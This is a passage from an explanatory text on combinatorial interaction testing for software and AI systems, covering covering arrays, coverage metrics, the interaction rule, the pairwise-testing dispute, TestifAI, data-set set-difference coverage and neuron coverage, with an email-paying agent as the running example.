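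Factors also rarely have the same number of values. The definition barely changes, and without constraints a suite needs at least as many tests as the product of the *t* largest numbers of values. The email agent's nine factors have between two and four values each, and the corrected model allows 273 pairs. Amount has four values and sender has three, and all twelve of their pairs are allowed, so any suite that covers every allowed pair needs at least twelve tests.

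### How orthogonal arrays differ

Scientists who plan experiments use a stricter design called an orthogonal array. In an orthogonal array of strength 2, every pair of values for any two factors appears the same number of times. Grömping notes that every orthogonal array is also a covering array, but the reverse is not true. The five-test array, for example, is not orthogonal because "prepare payments" with a working tool appears twice, while the other pairs of values for those two factors each appear once.

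Having each pair of values appear equally often helps an experimenter estimate how much each factor matters, because no value is combined with favourable values more often than its alternatives are. A tester who only wants to trigger a failure needs each pair just once. Balance can require more tests. In the ten-factor model, the number of tests in an orthogonal array must be a multiple of 16, and 16 is too few, so it needs at least 32, compared with 24 for a covering array.

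Balance sometimes requires no extra tests. Grömping describes a 1938 construction by the statistician R. C. Bose that covers every pair exactly once in *q*² tests, for up to *q* + 1 factors with *q* values each, when *q* is a prime or a power of a prime. Nine tests are enough for four three-valued factors, and 16 for five four-valued factors. These suites have the minimum length, *v*ᵗ, but the ten-factor model has too many factors for the 16-test version.

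### Measuring a suite that falls short

Many test suites were not built as covering arrays. A tester may have written the tests by hand or taken them from a log of real emails. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* observes that any set of tests covers some share of the *t*-way combinations, and that this share can be measured afterwards.

There is more than one way to turn the result into a percentage. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) uses an example with four two-valued factors, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 reproduce its figures. They contain all four pairs of values for *b* with *d* and for *c* with *d*, three of the four for *a* with each of the other factors, and two of the four for *b* with *c*.

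Total *t*-way coverage, also called total variable-value coverage, is the share of all combinations of *t* values that appear in some test. Here it is 19 of 24, or 79 per cent. Simple *t*-way coverage is the share of sets of *t* factors for which *every* combination of values appears. Here it is two of the six pairs, or 33 per cent. Minimum coverage is the lowest coverage of any set of *t* factors, which here is 50 per cent, for *b* and *c*. Kuhn and colleagues also define (*p*, *t*)-completeness, the share of sets of *t* factors whose coverage is at least *p*. At *p* = 0.75 this is five of six, or 83 per cent.

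These measures can rank two suites in opposite orders. Compare the thirty random tests of the ten-factor model with a suite that covers every pair of nine factors but never varies the tenth:

| Measure | 30 random tests | Tenth factor held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Total 2-way coverage | 86% | 85% |
| Simple 2-way coverage | about 5% | 80% |
| Minimum for any two factors | usually about 70% | 25% |

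The two suites have nearly identical total coverage. The random suite's gaps are spread thinly. Most pairs of factors are missing two or three of their sixteen value pairs, so on average only about two of the 45 pairs of factors are complete. The other suite's gaps all involve the tenth factor. If that factor is the state of the payment tool, the tester learns nothing about how the agent behaves when the tool fails, despite the suite's 85 per cent total coverage and 80 per cent simple coverage. Only the minimum coverage reveals this. Kuhn and colleagues call that measure particularly important, since a low value means that at least one set of factors has had little testing.

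### How the choice of factors sets the guarantee

A tester can also change what "every pair" means without changing the joint space. Suppose a model answers questions about pictures, and the tester wants to know whether it still answers correctly when the inputs are damaged. There are five families of image damage, such as blur and noise, and five families of text damage, such as typing errors and missing words. Each family has four levels of severity. That makes 20 damaged versions of an image and 20 of a question, or 400 combinations.

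One tester treats the image variant and the text variant as two factors with 20 values each. Covering every pair of values then requires all 400 combinations. Another tester uses four factors, which are image family (5 values), image strength (4), text family (5) and text strength (4). The minimum for pairwise coverage is then 25 tests, because the two family factors alone have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values.

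Bose's method gives such a suite. With the families numbered from 0 to 4 and the strengths from 0 to 3, the suite has one test for each pair of image family *a* and text family *b*. The image strength is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 5, and the text strength is the remainder when *a* + 2*b* is divided by 5. If a remainder is 4, any strength can be used. Every family then appears with every strength, and every image strength appears with every text strength.

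Both testers can truthfully report 100 per cent pairwise coverage of the same 400 combinations, although the first ran 400 tests and the second ran 25. The 25 tests are enough to catch a failure that occurs whenever blur and typing errors occur together, however mild. They may miss a failure that occurs only when the strongest blur is combined with the second level of typing errors, because that failure involves four values in the second tester's model, rather than two as in the first's.

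The second tester can buy back the difference by raising *t*:

| Factors | Coverage | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Image variant, text variant | every pair | 400 |
| Two families, two strengths | every pair | 25 |
| Two families, two strengths | every triple | 100 |
| Two families, two strengths | every set of four values | 400 |

The same is true of the ten-factor model. Joining its factors two by two gives five factors with sixteen values each. There are still 1,048,576 combinations, but covering every pair of values now takes 256 tests instead of 24. Splitting factors more finely reduces the number of tests but weakens the guarantee, so a claim of pairwise coverage is hard to interpret without the list of factors.

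### Which measures track fault detection

A coverage measure is useful if suites that score higher also find more faults. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, checked this on eight conventional programs, including the search tool grep, the compression tool gzip, the web system Drupal and the Linux kernel. For each program they made four input models, using the first 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of its factors and leaving the others at their defaults. They generated more than 270,000 suites of 2 to 50 tests, some at random and the others with a method that keeps each new test far from the earlier ones.

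They used R² to compare each suite's score on a measure with the share of known faults it found. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Total coverage worked best at strength 3, with a mean R² of 0.59 for both kinds of suite. Pairwise coverage tended to reach 100 per cent too early to separate good suites from better ones, while at higher strengths there were so many combinations that every suite covered only a small share.

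Simple coverage did worse, with a mean R² of about 0.44 at its best strength. It counts a set of factors only when the suite covers every combination of their values, so a suite that misses one of sixteen pairs scores the same as one that misses ten. The thirty random tests show this weakness, with 86 per cent total coverage but only 5 per cent simple coverage.

Qin and colleagues conclude that total coverage is the best predictor overall, but its lead is narrow. A weighted average of total coverage over several strengths had a slightly higher mean R², at 0.60. Another measure, discrepancy, describes how evenly the tests spread over the joint space. Its mean R² was 0.53 for random suites and 0.57 for spread-out ones, but these averages leave out the three largest programs, where calculating discrepancy took more than 24 hours. On the 20 input models with results for both measures, total coverage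 averages 0.56 for each kind of suite, so the two predict about equally well.

Programs also differed widely from these averages. For random suites, the R² of total coverage was 0.95 for grep with 80 per cent of its factors and 0.04 for gzip with 60 per cent. A tester could have predicted almost nothing about how many faults these gzip suites found from their coverage alone.

The study probably makes coverage look more useful than it is, for two reasons. First, a suite of 50 tests covers more combinations than a suite of two and also finds more faults, so some of the correlation comes from suite size alone. Second, for BusyBox (a collection of Unix tools), Drupal and Linux, the study defines each fault by the combinations of values that trigger it and counts the fault as found when a test contains one of them, so coverage and fault detection partly measure the same thing. None of the eight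 programs was an AI system, and the link between coverage and fault detection would be weaker for a language model that fails on some wordings of a combination but not on others.

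## Whether failures of AI systems come from a few factors at once

A covering array of strength *t* includes every combination of *t* values. Testers who use one hope that it will also expose every failure, but that follows only if five further statements are true.

### The argument for covering arrays

1. No failure needs more than *t* factors to take particular values.
2. The input model contains those factors and values, and allows them together.
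3. Every test that contains the triggering combination shows the failure, whatever wording and other values the tester picks.
4. The system gives the same output each time it runs the same test.
5. The oracle notices the failure.

Suppose all five conditions hold and the system has a failure. A combination of at most *t* values triggers it, and the input model allows that combination, so at least one test in the array contains it. That test fails and the oracle reports it. So if every test passes, the system has no failures.

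In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) conclude that if combinations of *n* or fewer parameters trigger every fault, testing all combinations of *n* parameters is "effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing", though they concede that nobody can know *n* in advance. They also require that the variables have few possible values and that the program's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. The behaviour of an agent that works through dozens of steps does depend on such sequences, so the claim does not cover it.

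The other premises don't reliably hold for the email agent either. Its tester once excluded messages that both announce new bank details and ask for money, so no suite built on that model could have caught a failure on such a message. An array of any strength also misses failures that depend on a value the tester left out. Kuhn and colleagues count the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as a failure with a single trigger, a horizontal velocity greater than Ariane 4's. If a tester had taken all the test velocities from Ariane 4 flights, even an array of strength six would have missed that failure.

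One value in a test can also hide the effect of another. Czerwonka's *Pairwise Testing in Real World*, a paper about Microsoft's test generator PICT, describes a routine that should reject a negative number in either of two inputs. If the programmer forgot to check the second input, a test that makes both negative will miss the mistake, because the routine stops at the first. Testers call this input masking. The email agent might stop as soon as it sees an unfamiliar sender, so the test would not show what it does with a bill one cent over its limit. Czerwonka recommends putting only one invalid value in each test, but the tester has to know which values are invalid, and it is often unclear which details will make a language model stop.

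Variable wording, variable output and an imperfect oracle also combine to weaken the guarantee. Suppose a faulty pair of values can cause a double payment for half the emails that fit it, and does so in 80 per cent of runs with those emails. If the oracle detects 80 per cent of double payments, a test containing the pair reports the failure with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. Twelve tests, each with a new email, would raise this to 99 per cent if the oracle's mistakes were independent. But if the oracle checks only the agent's own report, and the agent always reports one payment, more tests will not detect the failure.

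### How many factors trigger failures in ordinary software

The premise that few factors trigger each failure has more data behind it than the other premises. Researchers read failure reports and count the conditions needed to reproduce each failure. If a microwave oven fails when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, compiles six such studies. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed at most the stated number of factors.

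| System | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

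Covering every pair of factors would have guaranteed a test for nearly all the medical-device failures, but would have left almost half the collision-avoidance faults without one. No failure in the table needed more than six factors, and NIST (2016) reported that this was still true of every failure its own and other researchers had found. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

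The medical figures behind the rule may understate the share of failures that need several conditions at once. They come from 15 years of recalls registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 had reports detailed enough to count the conditions, so the researchers had to leave out the other 68 per cent. A failure that needs five conditions is probably harder to describe than one that needs a single bad value, so complicated failures may have been left out more often.

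The browser and server figures may instead overstate how many factors it takes to cause a failure. They come from bug reports on early releases of Mozilla and Apache, and when a report did not make clear whether a condition mattered, the researchers assumed it did. The NASA figures come from 329 error reports that developers filed while building and integrating a large system for scientific data. The collision avoidance figures come from faults that researchers planted, according to Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. Kuhn calls the evidence as a whole "certainly not conclusive".

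All the studies of natural faults are also limited to failures that somebody noticed and understood well enough to report, so a failure that needs ten factors could exist in any of these programs without appearing in the table. A larger collection does not remove this problem. Kuhn and colleagues also examined 3,045 reports of weaknesses that let an attacker make a system unavailable. One factor was enough for 93 per cent of them and three were enough for all, but these too were weaknesses that someone had already found.

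The guide suggests that the rule may come from the way people write programs. Programs branch on conditions such as "if pressure is below 10". Of 7,685 such conditions in aircraft software, 74 per cent involved one variable and 98 per cent involved no more than three; the maximum was 19. A faulty line inside two nested conditions runs only when both are true, so the failure depends on the variables in both. This would explain why most failures in the table involved more factors than a typical single condition contains.

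Kuhn and colleagues also suspect that testing and use remove the simple failures first and leave the complicated ones. The table gives mixed support for this. The medical devices and the network security software were both already in use, yet a single factor was enough to trigger 66 per cent of failures in the devices and only 17 per cent in the software. A tester therefore cannot choose *t* from a product's maturity alone.

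### The dispute over pairwise testing

Even if most failures need only two factors, a pairwise suite is worth building only if it works better than something simpler. *Pairwise Testing* (Bach and Schroeder, 2006) argues that the method doesn't deserve its reputation as a best practice. Bach calls combinatorial testing one of his favourite things, but he thinks the hype around pairwise testing needs debunking. A tester writing on DevelopSense credits the paper with a more nuanced account, and regrets having planned tests on one project when the urgent need was to operate and observe the product.

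The best experimental support for the criticism came from Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004). They injected faults into programs and found no significant difference in how well random suites and suites covering all combinations of *n* values detected the faults.

In a reply from NIST, *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out that nearly all the factors in Schroeder's two programs had only two or three values, a case in which random tests do well. With ten two-valued factors, a random suite as short as their pairwise suite covers 94 per cent of the pairs on average, so the experiment was comparing suites that covered almost the same pairs. With ten values per factor, a random suite of matching length covers only 82 per cent. Small gaps in coverage also matter more when a program has many faults. If there are ten independent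 faults, each triggered by one pair, a suite with 94 per cent of the pairs has only about a 54 per cent chance (0.94¹⁰) of including all ten triggers.

This explains why Schroeder might have found no difference, but it doesn't show that pairwise suites do better when factors have more values. The NIST team's own experiment gave evidence against that claim. The team tested a computer network simulator with 14 factors, most with four values, and looked for deadlocks, in which parts of the network wait for each other forever.

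| Combinations covered | Tests | Deadlocks, covering array | Deadlocks, random suites (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 28 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Triples | 161 | 2 to 3 | 3.0 |
| Sets of four | 752 | 14 | 11.7 |

Kuhn and colleagues report that random testing did significantly better than the pairwise suite, and that the array covering sets of four did significantly better than random testing. Both results are less certain than that sounds. The researchers built one array of each strength, ran it with five amounts of network traffic, and treated the five runs as separate evidence. About 2 per cent of all simulations ended in deadlock, so 28 tests would find none more than half the time by chance. The increase from 0 to 14 deadlocks also mostly reflects the number of tests, since the arrays for triples and for sets of four both found about one deadlock per 50 tests.

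They attribute the pairwise suite's poor result to its efficiency. A generator that packs all the pairs into very few tests may leave out combinations of four and five values that a random suite happens to include. This explanation makes sense, but their coverage figures do not. They say the 28 pairwise tests cover 76 per cent of all triples, although 28 tests of these 14 factors could cover at most 62 per cent. Their advice is still sound. They recommend that when a value in a covering array is free to vary, testers fill it at random instead of always using the same one.

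Czerwonka accepts that pairwise testing calls for caution, and PICT lets a tester cover triples among the factors that seem most dangerous and only pairs elsewhere. Kuhn and colleagues describe a study that shows why this choice matters. The study was of the Remote Agent, an early AI expert system that planned spacecraft operations without human help on NASA's Deep Space 1 mission. Pairwise testing found over 80 per cent of the bugs that led to a wrong plan or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in the system's engine and interfaces.

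### Why a neural network might break the rule

The Remote Agent was still a hand-written program with explicit conditions. If the interaction rule holds because of such conditions, there is no obvious reason to expect it to apply to a neural network, which computes its answer from all of its input at once and can fail through many small effects that add up.

A simplified image classifier might face ten kinds of slight damage to a picture, such as blur or noise, each either present or absent. Each kind that is present lowers the classifier's score for the right label by one point, and the classifier gets the picture wrong once it has lost eight points, so a failure requires at least eight kinds of damage at once. A test suite could cover every combination of values of any seven of the ten factors and still pass, because none of its tests has to include more than seven kinds of damage.

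Such a failure need not be rare. It occurs in 56 of the 1,024 combinations, so fifty random tests would have a 94 per cent chance of hitting at least one. A fault behind eight nested conditions in a conventional program would cause a failure in only four of the 1,024. The number of factors a failure needs is therefore a poor guide to how many random tests it takes to find it, because a failure can need many factors and still be easy to find when their effects add up.

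### Predicting three kinds of damage from two

Real classifiers are less orderly than this. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) measured how five of them respond to combined perturbations (kinds of damage). Their method, TestifAI, runs the tests with one or two perturbations and uses the results to predict accuracy under three or four, rather than trying to trigger every failure.

A single test in TestifAI is a large experiment. It damages every input in a data set in the same way and records the share that the model still classifies correctly:

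r_σ = (1/|D|) Σ 1[M(π_σ(x)) = y].

D is the data set, x an input and y its correct label. The setting σ lists the severity of each perturbation, π_σ applies the perturbations, and M gives the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The setting (2, 4, 0), for example, might mean mild blur, strong contrast and no change of scale.

Three perturbations, each at one of six severity levels from 0 (none) to 5, give 6³ = 216 tests. One test applies no perturbation, 15 apply one (3 × 5), 75 apply two (3 × 25) and 125 apply all three (5³). TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two perturbations and predicts the results of the other 125.

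The simplest prediction assumes that perturbations act independently. If accuracy is 0.9 under one perturbation, 0.8 under another and 0.7 under a third, Arif and colleagues expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the first two and 0.504 under all three. They propose checking the assumption on the 75 tests with two perturbations, using the chi-square statistic

χ² = Σ (r̂_σ − r_σ)² / (r_σ(1 − r_σ)/N),

where r_σ is the predicted accuracy, r̂_σ the observed accuracy and N the number of inputs. Each term compares the squared error with the error that chance alone would produce. If the assumption holds, a term averages about 1, so the sum over 75 tests should be near 75. With 10,000 inputs, a prediction of 0.72 and an observation of 0.74 add almost 20 to the sum, so even slight departures from independence soon show.

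However, multiplying accuracies counts the model's ordinary mistakes more than once. The driving-scene model in the study has an accuracy of 82.2 per cent on undamaged pictures. If two perturbations had no effect, the formula would predict 0.822 × 0.822, or 67.6 per cent, and the check would wrongly indicate that the two interact. Dividing the product by the accuracy on undamaged inputs would correct this for two perturbations. With three perturbations, all three may not be independent together even if each pair is, though Arif and colleagues consider this kind of independence likely in realistic cases.

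For the main experiments they used a random forest instead, which can learn how perturbations interact. It consists of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts the results into groups by questions such as "is the blur above level 2?" and predicts the share of right answers in each group. The forest averages the trees' predictions.

The training results never include three perturbations at once, so each tree groups a combination of three with cases that have two or fewer. The forest therefore cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest one measured in those cases. If a third perturbation pushes accuracy below that level, the forest's prediction will be too high.

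The five models recognised handwritten digits, everyday objects, road scenes and German traffic signs, and judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Arif and colleagues report that TestifAI predicted average accuracy under three and four perturbations with an error below 7 per cent, using 60 to 80 per cent fewer model runs. Skipping the 125 triples saves 58 per cent of the runs. Feeding inputs in batches of 100 and stopping a test once its estimate settles raised the saving to between 62 and 83 per cent on four of the five tasks.

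Prediction errors were larger when all three perturbations were strong. In the 27 tests that set all three to level 3 or above, predicted average accuracy was off by as much as 10.9 percentage points. More than 90 per cent of individual predictions were within 10 points, but that figure covers all 216 tests, including those used for training. The predictions that matter here are those for the 125 tests that combined all three perturbations. If all the larger errors fell in those tests, up to 17 per cent of their predictions could have been off by more than 10 points.

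The study also supports starting with the tests that apply the fewest perturbations. The forest predicted the remaining tests better when it trained on tests in order, from one perturbation upwards, than when it trained on the same number picked at random. The number of tests that could be skipped grows quickly as perturbations are added. With four perturbations there are 1,296 tests, and only 171 of them apply two or fewer. Arif and colleagues found that adding some tests with three perturbations improved the predictions further, and they recommend this to anyone who suspects complicated interactions.

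### Why a good average does not clear a single input

TestifAI's forest receives only the severity levels. It therefore gives the same prediction for every picture in the data set under a given setting and cannot identify which pictures will fail.

A failure that occurs only when three perturbations combine can barely change such an average. The traffic-sign data set has 12,630 test pictures. Suppose the model misreads 126 of them, all stop signs, only when darkening, video errors and blur occur together. Accuracy under those settings drops by one percentage point, well inside the method's error of up to 7 per cent. The forest's prediction would look very accurate, even though a car using the model could drive through a stop sign under those conditions.

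The low average error is therefore not evidence for the interaction rule, which is about every failure, not the typical result. It does show that, for these five models, pairs of perturbations provide much of the information about overall accuracy, which helps when comparing models or deciding where to test more.

Some of the recorded failures may not be real failures. Enough damage can make a sign impossible for anyone to read, but the oracle still counts any label other than the original as a failure. Arif and colleagues tried to screen out such pictures with an automatic image-quality score, but found recognisable and unrecognisable pictures with the same score.

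### Counting triggers in a language model

The question-comparison model was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model used here only to choose between two labels. The perturbations were small edits, such as typing errors and synonyms. Neither this experiment nor the NIST table shows how many factors are behind a chatbot's or an agent's failures.

A tester could start from a combination in which the email agent sometimes pays twice, change one factor at a time and see whether the failure goes away. One run of each version might be enough for a conventional program, but for the agent the tester has to compare failure rates. If the original combination fails in 40 per cent of runs, the tester needs about 80 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 20 per cent. With ten factors of four values each, there are 30 single changes to try, so tracing this one failure takes roughly 2,500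 runs.

A failure may still not have a definite number of factors. Suppose the agent pays a bill twice in 2 per cent of ordinary runs, in 6 per cent when the payment tool times out, in 6 per cent when the owner has told it to pay every bill, and in 40 per cent when both happen. Either factor alone can cause the failure, but it is common only when both are present. Whether this counts as a one-factor or a two-factor failure depends on the failure rate the tester sets as the threshold and on how finely the input model splits the factors.

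Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo proposed choosing *t* from experience. If a long record shows that failures in similar systems never needed more than four factors, testers would cover all combinations of five. For language models, that record would have to hold for new models too. Anthropic's reruns of its security incidents give reason to doubt that it would, because similar clues changed one Claude model's behaviour far more than another's. Larger values of *t* also require many more tests. Kuhn and colleagues estimated that covering every set of four values among 20 factors with ten values each takes about 20,000 tests. Running each test with twelve different emails would bring the total to 240,000, and the suite could still miss a failure that needs five factors.

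## Coverage of data sets and of a network's neurons

So far, coverage has meant the share of a test plan's combinations that at least one test contains. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for how many combinations appear in a data set, and for how much of a neural network becomes active while it runs a test suite.

Both ideas address a gap in older methods. Life-critical aviation software must pass tests that exercise the conditions behind each decision in its code. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that this requirement doesn't fit neural networks, whose behaviour depends more on inputs than on lines of code. They add that even perfect code coverage would reveal little about how a system responds to rare inputs.

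### Which combinations a data set contains

A model learns from examples, so it helps to know which combinations those examples include. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a way to compare two data sets on this basis. The combinatorial coverage of a single data set is the same as a test suite's total *t*-way coverage, with examples in place of tests. Their new measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, compares a data set T with another data set S:

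SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|.

Here Tᵗ and Sᵗ are the sets of all combinations of *t* values that appear in T and S respectively, so the top of the fraction counts the combinations that appear in T but not in S. Despite the measure's name, a high value means a large gap. At 0, S contains every combination in T, and at 1 it contains none of them. If S is the training data and T comes from real use, the measure is the share of combinations in real use that are missing from the training data.

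In the slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) illustrate the problem with a classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. Suppose its training set had 1,000 pictures of wolves in snow and 1,000 of huskies on city streets. Both animals and both backgrounds appear, but only two of the four possible animal-background pairs do, so pairwise coverage is 50 per cent. The classifier can label every picture correctly using only the background, and it will also pass a test on pictures held back from the same collection.

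Now a mountain town uses the classifier on wolves in snow, huskies in snow and huskies on streets. One of these three pairs is missing from the training set, so SDCC²(town, training) is 33 per cent. In the other direction, SDCC²(training, town) is 0, because the town's pictures include both pairs from the training set.

Adding another million pictures of wolves in snow would not change any of these figures. Adding one picture of a husky in snow would reduce the town's gap to zero, although one picture in 2,001 would probably not change what the classifier learned. The measure detects combinations that are absent, but not ones that are too rare to learn from, and it detects this gap only if somebody has listed the background as a factor.

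Testers can use the same formula to compare a test suite with a record of real use. The email agent's corrected input model allows 273 pairs of values. Suppose a suite covers 240 of these pairs and misses 33, and a log of last year's emails contains 180. If 20 of the 33 missed pairs appear in the log, SDCC²(log, suite) is 20/180, or 11 per cent. The tester could then add those 20 pairs to the suite first.

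### Aircraft in two halves of California

Lanus and colleagues tried their measure on transfer learning, which here means predicting how well a model trained on one data set will work on another. The task was to decide whether a satellite picture contains an aircraft. One data set came from southern California and the other from northern California. Workshop slides on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describe each picture by 12 features and divide the range of each feature into three equal parts, which gives 594 possible pairs of values.

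| | Southern set | Northern set |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Share of all valid combinations it contains | 83% | 93% |
| Share of the other set's combinations it contains | 88% | 98% |

The model trained on the larger, southern set lost accuracy on northern pictures, while the model trained on the smaller, northern set lost none on southern ones. The abstract of *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* calls this result counter-intuitive. Set difference coverage gives a possible reason. The southern set lacks 12 per cent of the combinations in the northern set, but the northern set lacks only 2 per cent of those in the southern set.

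This illustrates why the number of pictures is a poor measure of variety. It is weak evidence that the coverage measure predicts accuracy, because there was only one pair of data sets, and a coin toss would get the direction right half the time.

A further experiment in the 2024 slides used RarePlanes, a collection of aircraft pictures, and systematically included or excluded particular values. Gaps in the training data's coverage of biome (the type of landscape), hour of day and image resolution made a statistically significant difference to the F1 score, but gaps in season and camera angle did not. A coverage percentage counts all these gaps equally, so two training sets with the same percentage could differ greatly in how much their gaps matter.

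### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in an earlier paper with the same title as the slides, ran a more detailed test. They took 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and rotated each one by 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 degrees. They described every picture by four factors:

- the digit itself (10 values)
- whether the digit has a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do (2 values)
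- how much ink it contains (4 levels)
- its region on a map of similar pictures (25 values).

The map came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. Cody and colleagues reduced those numbers to two coordinates and divided the resulting square into 25 equal parts. Each picture contains six pairs of values, one for each pair of factors.

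They then trained a classifier on 9,000 upright pictures and tested it at each angle.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright set's pairs missing from rotated set | Rotated set's pairs missing from upright set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues point out that the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated pictures rises steadily as accuracy falls. The share of rotated pairs missing from the upright pictures is 7 per cent at both 15 and 75 degrees, although accuracy is 95 per cent at the first angle and 20 per cent at the second. A tester would expect this second gap to cause errors, because those pairs were not in the classifier's training data.

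The aircraft result is the opposite of the digit result. The aircraft model lost accuracy when the *test* pictures contained many combinations missing from training. If the digit pattern held for aircraft, the model trained on northern pictures should have lost accuracy instead. The two experiments therefore don't support a single rule for predicting accuracy from set difference coverage.

The correlation also depended on the choice of factors. It disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the map region, because rotating a digit barely changes its loops or its amount of ink. With the region included, both the gap and the error rate increased with the rotation angle, so the angle alone would have predicted accuracy just as well.

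Their results for individual pictures are more convincing. They called a rotated picture covered if all six of its pairs appeared in the upright set, and uncovered otherwise.

| Rotation | Covered pictures | Accuracy | Uncovered pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 60° | 7,874 | 31% | 2,126 | 10% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

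At the same angle, the classifier did much worse on uncovered pictures than on covered ones, so a tester who wants a hard test set could start with the uncovered pictures. But the classifier still got 69 per cent of covered pictures wrong at 60 degrees. Covered pictures accounted for about three-quarters of its errors at that angle and more than nine-tenths at 15 degrees.

Cody and colleagues also used coverage to choose training data. One classifier learned from 9,000 pictures at 15 degrees, and another from 4,000 each at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both scored 99 per cent at 15 degrees. On 30,000 pictures at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the second classifier had 232 uncovered pictures, compared with 1,337 for the first, and its overall accuracy works out at about 85 per cent, compared with 73 per cent. The comparison is unfair because the second classifier had a third more training pictures, and some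 of them were at 30 degrees, one of the three test angles.

Training on uncovered pictures did not always help. When Cody and colleagues trained the upright classifier further on uncovered pictures alone, its accuracy on rotated digits did not improve. Mixing such pictures into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Sampling from whole map regions that contained uncovered pictures did help. The 2024 slides cite a study in which a few pictures chosen by set difference coverage improved a model more than the same number chosen at random. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) summarizes earlier work as showing that the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on the data set.

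Cody and colleagues recommend the approach to customers who cannot see inside the models they buy, but these customers still need the training data or a good description of it. A firm that builds an email agent on a commercial language model usually has neither, so it can compare its tests with its own emails but not with the model's training data.

### From lines of code to neurons

Neuron coverage measures the network rather than the data: it is the share of neurons that at least one test makes active. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from earlier units into one output, and it counts as active when that output exceeds a threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017.

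Neuron coverage was modeled on code coverage, the share of a program that runs during testing. A test can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs, so an untested line is a clear warning. A neuron that stays below its threshold is a weaker warning, because the network still computes its output and wrong answers usually come from many neurons contributing slightly too much or too little. Activating each neuron once may therefore bring the network no closer to a mistake.

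Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, tried to capture how neurons act together. Their tool, DeepCT, treats each neuron as a factor with two values, active if its output is above zero and inactive otherwise. A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible patterns of activity. But it has only 2,016 pairs of neurons, each with four possible combinations of states, so there are 8,064 combinations to cover.

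Ma and colleagues measure the result using "sparse" and "dense" coverage, which are simple and total coverage with neurons in place of factors. In their example, four tests on four neurons produce the patterns 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111, which give 67 per cent sparse and 83 per cent dense coverage.

A tester can set the email agent's permission directly but can change a neuron's state only through the network's input. DeepCT therefore starts from a real picture and uses a mathematical solver to look for the smallest change to the pixels that produces the desired neuron states. There may be combinations of states that no input can produce, in which case full coverage is impossible and nobody knows the highest coverage that can be reached.

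Ma and colleagues tested two small digit-recognition networks for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network change its answer. They began with 1,000 pictures that the networks classified correctly and made 10,000 random variants of each. This exposed errors on 266 pictures. They removed those, picked 50 of the remaining 734 and ran DeepCT on them. After DeepCT had worked through every layer, about 10 per cent of the tests it generated were adversarial examples, compared with none of the random tests.

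Random testing could hardly have found any errors, because the researchers had kept only pictures on which it had already found none. The experiment shows that DeepCT can find errors that 10,000 random variants miss, but not that coverage was the reason. A solver that looks for small changes to a picture might find such errors without counting pairs of neurons.

### The dispute over natural inputs

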